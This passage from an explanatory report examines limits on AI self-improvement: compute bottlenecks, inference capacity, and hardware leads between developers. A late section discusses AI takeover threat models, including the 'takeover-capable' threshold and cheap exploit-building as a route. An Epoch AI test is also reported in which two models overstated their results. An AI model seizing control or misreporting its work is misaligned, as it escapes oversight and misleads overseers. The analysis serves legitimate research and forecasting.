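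He also finds the lower ceilings hard to believe. An unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and remove waste from every part of the software. He thinks this would speed up progress at least tenfold and probably more than thirtyfold. He bases this mainly on his own judgment and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a skeptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

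Finally, a developer needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as building better tools around an existing model. But the gains from a single route can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, so perfecting it can only double its speed. Any part of the system that AI can't improve will then hold back the rest.

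Davidson concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite the shortage of computing power. He also says the value of *ρ* within his range makes little difference in the early stages, but the formula doesn't really support this. With a thousand times today's research labor, the pace is 32 times today's if *ρ* is 0 but only 10 times if it is −0.2.

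### Spending at four AI developers

The obvious improvement on factory data is to measure substitution in AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method relies on changes in prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the two are easy to substitute, developers should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate the size of that response:

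**ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + constant**

*K* is research computing power, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is roughly the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

The elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor is estimated at 2.58. That means the two replace each other easily, so more AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on fixed hardware.

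Whitfill and Wu then change one assumption and suppose that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so the same amount of computing power supports fewer useful experiments as those runs grow. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. In economic theory, the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labor can't replace experiments at all, and adding researchers without adding experiments wouldn't speed up progress.

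The two versions give different results because computing power became cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computing power fell. Labor's share of research spending fell over the decade. If developers were buying computing power, this suggests that they were replacing labor with it as it got cheaper. But if they were buying frontier experiments, they spent a growing share of their budget on something as its price rose, which usually means that buyers have no good substitute for it.

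The dispute depends largely on how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. A developer that could learn the same lesson from an experiment a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this ability doesn't change the result if it stays constant. But if AI researchers kept getting better at it, the number of useful experiments could grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

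If frontier experiments are essential, a software explosion is unlikely. Whitfill and Wu show that it would then require improvements to become easier to find as software got better, by enough that human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

Their data aren't enough to determine which version is right. They had no figures for each company's research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third as large as training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same year is that experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the frontier-experiment result could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of such experiments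 constant.

### Two economics papers from autumn 2026

Much of the earlier work is about what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Two economics papers from September and October 2026 instead use recent trends to examine whether the feedback loop can sustain itself while people still do part of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate from past trends in software efficiency and research effort that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

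The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

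Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining over this period. But the trend was rising, which the average does not show. Each new point may be worth more than the last, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Other evidence suggests that current AI agents run out of research ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The returns to spending on human researchers lasted much longer.

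Past improvements in software have helped large training runs much more than small ones, which may limit software progress when hardware is fixed. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless beyond a certain point until the developer had more computing power. However, developers may have found this kind of improvement because they expected more chips every year. A developer or an AI system that expected no new chips might look for other kinds of improvement.

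Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, leaving less AI labor for each.

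Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability but 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above 1 because the work AI can do with a given amount of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from ranges based on published estimates. Both versions of *r* were above 1 in 49% of them. This figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect weak and conflicting data. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the combinations, which is the more reliable result.

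These results make an explosion look less certain than an *r* of 1.2 to 1.9 would suggest, and they leave out the need for computing power to run experiments, which Tadepalli says could be one of the biggest obstacles. But the model also assumes that AI never takes over the last human tasks, and it barely accounts for AI becoming far better than people at choosing research directions. Either development could make an explosion more likely.

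### How many years of progress could fit into one

Forethought's forecast by Davidson and Thomas Houlden starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. The forecast draws its inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
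|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| *r* when AI takes over the research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would produce at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce at least ten years' worth. They put the chances of the same gains within four months at about 40% and 10%. A year's worth of progress means a tenfold increase in effective compute, the recent annual rate from hardware and software together. Three years' worth is therefore a thousandfold increase, which they compare with the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

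The median *r* of 1.2 depends on a series of judgments. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to include improvements after training. Fixed hardware then cuts the estimate by more than half. They lower it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer explore larger scales of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030.

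The forecast also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 (*ρ* = 0), which puts no limit on the speed of software progress. This assumption matters a great deal for the larger jumps. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of total progress in one year requires software to improve at an average of six times its recent pace. With equal weights and a *ρ* of −0.4, the ceiling of 5.7 narrowly rules this out.

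With a *ρ* of −0.2, three years' worth of software progress is possible, and even ten years' worth is not quite ruled out. Ten years' worth would require software to improve, on average, 20 times as fast as it has recently. Under the formula, that speed requires about 100,000 times today's research labor, and the forecast starts with 900 times.

Training new models also takes time, but the forecast chances stay about the same in a variant where the developer retrains its models from scratch. In that variant, the developer uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training runs.

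An increase in effective compute might not bring equal gains in every field. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Chan and colleagues explain that models can learn such tasks from their own attempts, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower, more expensive real-world experiments. A developer could therefore get far ahead in AI research and cyberattacks while its lead in medicine or manufacturing remained modest.

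### AI systems as researchers in 2026

The dispute over computing power would matter less if AI systems could learn more from each experiment than people do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours.

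Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same AI coder. They compared each system with the best expert attempt on the same task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it could typically match a result that took them 40 hours of chip time in about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

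If that trend continued for a year, it would be equivalent to having 16 times as much computing power for experiments. The world's stock of AI chips would take more than two years to grow 16-fold, even at 3.3-fold a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

The result is much less conclusive for the largest experiments, because all the tasks fit on one chip and gave quick, clear feedback. The test leaves open whether AI can judge from small experiments what will work in a frontier training run, and Whitfill and Wu's two results differ on this point. The quality of the final solutions, regardless of the computing power used, also improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The newer models seem to reach good answers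 sooner, but the quality of those answers doesn't seem to have improved as much.

Inventing new methods is harder still. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test in which two AI models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had already been exposed to the method.

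Prime Intellect ran a similar test of AI research agents without internet access, partly because earlier agents may have relied too heavily on existing work. It found that models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked all resembled ideas already in the research literature.

AI can speed up a laboratory without inventing new methods, since much of AI research consists of debugging, tuning and testing known ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one AI model carrying out a late stage of another's training with fairly vague instructions. It also reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major new approaches. People made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions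 about research direction, though Anthropic added that full self-improvement had not yet arrived.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

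Both accounts could be true. As improvements get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to maintain its pace, and AI may now be supplying much of that extra effort. Kavukcuoglu has a commercial reason to emphasize AI's contribution, so the October figures are the better evidence that progress had not yet accelerated. But they come from a laboratory where people still guided most of the work and computing power was still growing, so they can't show how fast software would improve if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

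## Inference: how much work existing hardware can do

A developer that has trained a better model can start using it almost at once. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, which the developer can copy to any data center with suitable chips. The chips load the weights into memory and start producing tokens, the pieces of words a language model reads and writes. Because this requires no construction, Chan and colleagues expect improved systems to be used in AI research almost immediately.

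How much work the new model can do depends on the chips available to run it. Every token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a fleet of chips can perform only so many per second. The developer therefore has to trade off how many copies it runs, how fast they run, and how long they think about each problem, which can range from seconds to days.

### Counting the copies

The number of copies that can run at the same time is roughly:

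**N = (F × u) ÷ (f × v)**

- *N* is the number of copies.
- *F* is the number of operations per second the fleet could perform at full speed.
- *u* is utilization, the share of that speed it actually reaches.
- *f* is the number of operations needed to produce one token.
- *v* is the number of tokens per second each copy produces.

(*F* and *N* had other meanings in earlier formulas.) *Counting AGIs* (2024) uses a simpler version, dividing all the available computing power by the amount one human-level AI would need.

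Take a fleet of one million H100-equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. *F* is then 10²¹. If utilization is 10%, each token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations and each copy produces 50 tokens per second:

**N = (10²¹ × 0.1) ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ × 50) = 5 million**

That is five copies per H100-equivalent.

A model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter, so 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token corresponds to 200 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a range of 50 billion to 300 billion for GPT-5 and assumes utilization of 5% to 30%. Utilization is low because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. One read can serve many copies, which raises utilization but slows each copy's output.

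The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Fewer copies | More copies |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 2.5 million at 5% | 15 million at 30% |
| Operations per token | 3.3 million at 6 × 10¹¹ | 20 million at 10¹¹ |
| Tokens per second per copy | 500,000 at 500 | 25 million at 10 |
| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | 500,000 at 100,000 | 24 million at 4.8 million |

The largest fleet in the table is the size projected for Anthropic at the end of 2026. One million H100-equivalents would run 1.7 million copies with the least favorable values for both utilization and operations per token, and 60 million with the most favorable values for both.

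The developer can mostly choose how fast each copy runs. In the formula, 500,000 fast copies produce as many tokens as 5 million copies running at a tenth of the speed. In practice, the fast copies would produce fewer tokens in total, because each chip would serve fewer copies at a time and so run at lower utilization.

### Why H100-equivalents are a poor measure of inference

The formula counts only arithmetic, but *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that inference also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs more than 12 times the memory of a single H100, so it has to be split across multiple chips that constantly exchange results.

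The AA-AgentPerf benchmark uses recorded coding jobs to measure how many AI agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GPU for Nvidia's GB300 and 1.4 for its older H200. This 41-fold difference is far larger than the difference in arithmetic speed. Nvidia attributes the result partly to the fast links that join 72 GPUs into one system. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less computing power to run than the leading American models, so the same chips could probably run fewer copies of a leading developer's best model.

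Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore run very different numbers of copies. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The next generation of chips may bring another large jump in efficiency. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems did up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 systems. This is Nvidia's own best case, and getting the gain requires new chips. But a shipment already in the pipeline could add many more copies than you would expect from its size in H100-equivalents.

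### From copies to researchers

A copy that runs day and night at 50 tokens per second produces 4.3 million tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000 tokens. On that basis, each copy does the work of almost nine researchers, and the 5 million copies in the example do the work of 43 million.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They start from an estimate that OpenAI can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day, about half the output of the fleet in the example. The two results are close only because both use the same number of tokens for a researcher's day of work.

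The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that an AI would need to write 500,000 tokens to match a top researcher's day of work. That figure is the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks, and the number needed to match a top researcher may be very different. If it were 50 million, the estimate of 43 million researchers would fall to 430,000.

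Epoch AI developed the method that Chan and colleagues follow, and its own estimate shows how much the answer depends on this step. It estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could produce 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted them into human workers in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. This gives 80 million workers.
- On software tasks timed by METR, GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens for eight hours' worth of human work. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

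Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. An older approach divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gives only about 100,000 workers.

All these worker counts apply only to tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees. Running more copies wouldn't necessarily fix this. Tadepalli points out that no number of first-year computer science students could plausibly do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

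If models do reach that level at today's running costs, even the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, two million AI researchers, would be at least 200 times the number of human researchers at the leading AI developers. Those companies together have roughly 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. How much the AI researchers would speed up research would also depend on the chips available for their experiments.

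The number of possible copies is also growing quickly. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. Working without breaks, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could instead run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are worldwide totals, and delays in data center construction could postpone some of the capacity.

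### How efficiency gains act like new hardware

In the formula, halving the operations per token has the same effect as doubling the fleet. The million H100-equivalents would run 10 million copies instead of 5 million, with no additional chips or power. A developer can also reduce the number of tokens each task takes, which leaves the number of copies the same but lets each finish its work sooner.

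Developers can get more work out of existing hardware by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) or by training a model to reason more concisely. They can also use a small model to draft several tokens that the large model then checks together. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example of falling token use on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

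The savings are very large over longer periods. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. The lowest cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

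If a fixed fleet became 13 times as efficient in a year, it could run 65 million copies instead of 5 million. But part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, which don't help a developer that can't get new ones. Another part may come from lower profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance, until competition lowers the price. A developer running its own model doesn't pay that premium, so it gains no copies when it disappears.

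A better figure for a fixed fleet is Tadepalli's central estimate that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, which would turn 5 million copies into 12.5 million within a year. That is still about as fast as the world's AI computing capacity grows, and it doesn't include gains from new chips. But the estimate is very uncertain, since Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

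Customers may see much smaller savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analyzed 3,208 models and found that their posted prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, so both results can be right. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's estimated annual rate by more than half.

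### Why the newest capabilities stay expensive

The 13-fold figure is the fall in price for a fixed level of performance. Researchers pick a score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it, so they can start only after some model has reached it. The figure therefore doesn't cover new capabilities, which may at first be more expensive to run than anything the developer has run before.

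*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold. The leading models got bigger, did more reasoning, and did work that earlier models couldn't do at any price.

The price of a new capability may then fall quickly. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. But distillation, one of the main sources of savings, requires the large model to exist first. Epoch AI adds that distilled models seem more brittle and that benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities. Below some minimum size, a model probably can't be a capable general agent, however well its developer trains it.

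A sudden-takeover scenario depends on the newest capabilities in their first weeks. The average annual fall in inference cost is a poor guide to how many copies of a new model a developer could afford to run in those weeks.

### Gains from longer reasoning and parallel attempts

A model usually does better on hard problems if it can use more computing power to answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it published a chart showing that about 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on the AIME, a difficult high school mathematics contest, from around 20% to around 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from its successes and failures, raised the score only from about 33% to 66%.

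The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this that developers would need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI thinks this conclusion is too strong, because the chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and training methods have probably improved since. But it agrees that for problems a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference is often more efficient. Reinforcement learning can also make new tasks possible, but often by teaching the model to make good use of longer reasoning, which takes more compute every time the model runs.

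Running many attempts in parallel is another way to use more inference. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 300 give 95%. Repeated attempts work well for computer code or mathematical proofs, where a machine can check which attempt succeeded. They work less well for a business strategy, since someone has to recognize the best answer, and they don't help if each attempt has no chance of success.

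Having a model think longer delays the result more than running many attempts in parallel. At 50 tokens per second, a 500,000-token task takes 2.8 hours. If the model has to think 100 times as long, the task takes almost 12 days, and adding copies of the model doesn't shorten the wait. A hundred parallel attempts still take only 2.8 hours, but they occupy 100 copies.

Ordinary use is also moving toward longer tasks. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A developer with a new model is therefore unlikely to have much idle inference capacity, and would have to take most of the capacity it needs from its customers.

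### Whether too little inference could prevent a takeover

Suppose a breakthrough model can outthink its rivals, but only by using 100 times as many tokens per task as in the earlier example. The fleet that could replace 43 million researchers can now replace 430,000. The developer could get back to 43 million by making the model 100 times as efficient, but at past rates this would take more than a year:

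| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Cost of a newly reached score | 1.1 years |
| 13-fold | Average cost of a fixed score | 1.8 years |
| 4.7-fold | Cost of a score reached two years earlier | 3.0 years |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's central estimate | 5.0 years |

Scarce inference could therefore delay a leader's advantage well beyond the first few weeks, but it might delay the next round of AI research less. Even 430,000 top researchers would be more than 40 times the combined staff of the leading developers, and they could start by reducing the compute the model needs. The fleet would provide more researchers than those companies already employ unless the model used over 4,000 times as many tokens per task as in the original example.

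Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, apply the same reasoning to takeover. They call an AI *takeover-capable* if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over, with some group of human allies if necessary, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. They note that an AI that could take over with enough parallel copies might still fall below this threshold if there were too little inference compute to run them.

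Some methods of takeover, such as breaking into computers, may need relatively little inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. At $3 per H100-equivalent hour, one million H100-equivalents could do about 70,000 jobs of that size a day. A shortage of inference would do little to stop an AI that could succeed with only a few such attacks.

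A plan that required AI to replace much of a country's workforce would need far more computing power. *Counting AGIs* gives the US workforce as 135 million full-time workers in 2024. At 500,000 tokens per worker per day, the example fleet could in theory do a third of their work, but only 0.3% if the work took 100 times as many tokens. An AI with such a plan would have to wait for more chips or much better efficiency.

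Greenblatt and Mallen doubt that hardware would usually be the obstacle. If AI that outperforms top human experts arrives before 2040, they think there is about a 75% chance that developers could build takeover-capable AI without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They put the chance that developers actually do so at about 60%. They call these personal estimates that they might well change, partly because they are unsure how capable an AI would need to be to take over.

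## How the limits affect the distance between the leader and its rivals

A shortage of chips or electricity slows every developer, so its effect on the leader's advantage depends on where that advantage comes from. If the leader only has more money, long lead times help its rivals, because the leader can't turn that money into computing power for a year or two and the rivals can place their own orders in the meantime. If the leader has better software or ordered scarce equipment first, the delays preserve its lead, because rivals can't quickly buy enough computing power to catch up.

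### A one-year head start

Suppose developers A and B each have one million H100-equivalents, and earlier orders bring each of them another million a year. New orders take two years to arrive. A now orders an extra four million, and B places the same order a year later. Their computing stocks, in millions of H100-equivalents, are then:

| Year | Developer A | Developer B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
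| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |

The gap lasts from when A's order arrives until B's does. That is one year, because B ordered one year later, and it would still be one year if lead times were five years instead of two. B can shorten the gap only by reacting sooner. Long lead times help B do that, since satellite images can show a large data center long before it runs. If B had noticed A's plans after a month and ordered at once, it would have been behind for only a month.

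Scarce supply makes the gap last longer. If A's order fills the production slots that B would have used, B might have to wait three years instead of two, and A would stay ahead until year 4. Late buyers of memory face this danger because SK hynix already describes its output through 2029 as effectively sold out.

The gap may also never close. If A places an order every year that triples its computing power, and B always does the same a year later, A will have three times as much as B from year 2 onward. B catches up only if A runs short of money or supplies.

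It is even harder to match a software breakthrough by buying chips. Suppose neither developer places the extra order, and after a year A finds a way to make each chip three times as productive. To match A by year 3, B would have to immediately order eight million chips on top of the four million it would otherwise have by then. B would still be far behind for the two years it took them to arrive. Copying A's method instead might take only weeks or months.

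### The leading American developers

Since 2024, no company has held the record for the largest AI data center for a full year. Epoch AI estimates that the record passed from Google to xAI in September 2024, to Amazon's site for Anthropic in June 2025, to Microsoft in October and back to Amazon in December. xAI regained it with Colossus 2 in June 2026. Meta probably never held the record, according to Epoch AI's corrected figures, though it had seemed to take it twice in the first half of 2026.

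Each new record was about 20 to 60% above the old one, which is only two to five months of growth, since the record has been doubling every seven months. Such close competition would be expected if the companies order from the same suppliers and wait about equally long. But the closeness doesn't prove that lead times caused it, because the companies also had similar ambitions and a great deal of money.

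A developer's largest site can be a poor guide to its total computing power. xAI (now SpaceXAI) had the largest site in the world in early 2025, but at the end of that year it had the smallest computing stock of the five leading American developers. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column converts each developer's distance from OpenAI into time, assuming that computing stocks grow fourfold a year:

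| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 9 |

Google DeepMind may really have been first. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI often estimates computing power from electric power and spending. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it must also judge how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI laboratory.

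Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in computing power. OpenAI had 1.8 times as much as Anthropic at the end of 2024 and 1.5 times as much a year later. Epoch AI expects both companies' computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would keep the ratio at 1.5. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

SpaceXAI has probably fallen further behind in the computing power it uses itself, because SpaceX now rents so much of its hardware to Anthropic and Google. Rentals like these can change the ranking within a month, faster than new construction can.

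### China's shortage of chips

Chinese developers face tighter limits than American ones. US export controls restrict which AI chips they can buy, and also restrict Chinese chipmakers' access to memory and factory equipment. Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the data center has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

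The estimate uses satellite images and excludes one of the campus's three zones, which had too little cooling for modern AI chips. The other two zones had three buildings in operation and a fourth that looked complete. Based on Huawei's chip sales, those buildings probably contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly three quarters of the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B.

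The 90% interval for Horinger's estimated capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger is also growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first operating building to June 2025. It projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 3% of the 4.1 million that Meta's Hyperion, the largest site, is supposed to have then. This projection counts only buildings already under construction, and one report suggests the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

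Electricity doesn't seem to be the main constraint at Horinger. The site uses 170 megawatts of IT power and gets only about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. China has abundant energy, so Huawei can use less efficient chips, but it can't get enough of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

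More memory alone wouldn't close that gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but produce only 11% as much computing power.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says the United States as a whole has about nine times as much computing power as China. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

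Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the US doesn't. At these ratios, China has at most 10 to 12.5% of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI was using about 9% of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025, so a Chinese developer with every AI chip in the country would have a slightly larger share than OpenAI had then. That developer would be a serious competitor, but it would have to combine Huawei and Nvidia chips in many separate data centers, and other Chinese companies would lose their hardware.

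Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad to get computing power they couldn't import. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. This is weak evidence about what will happen, because the sources are anonymous and the forecast is for the worst case. But if it is even roughly right, Moonshot has depended heavily on foreign hardware, and its past releases are a poor guide to what it could do with Chinese chips alone.

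### How far behind the models are

The hardware gap is much larger than the gap between the models. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers, so their distance from the best closed models is a rough measure of how well software can make up for a shortage of hardware.

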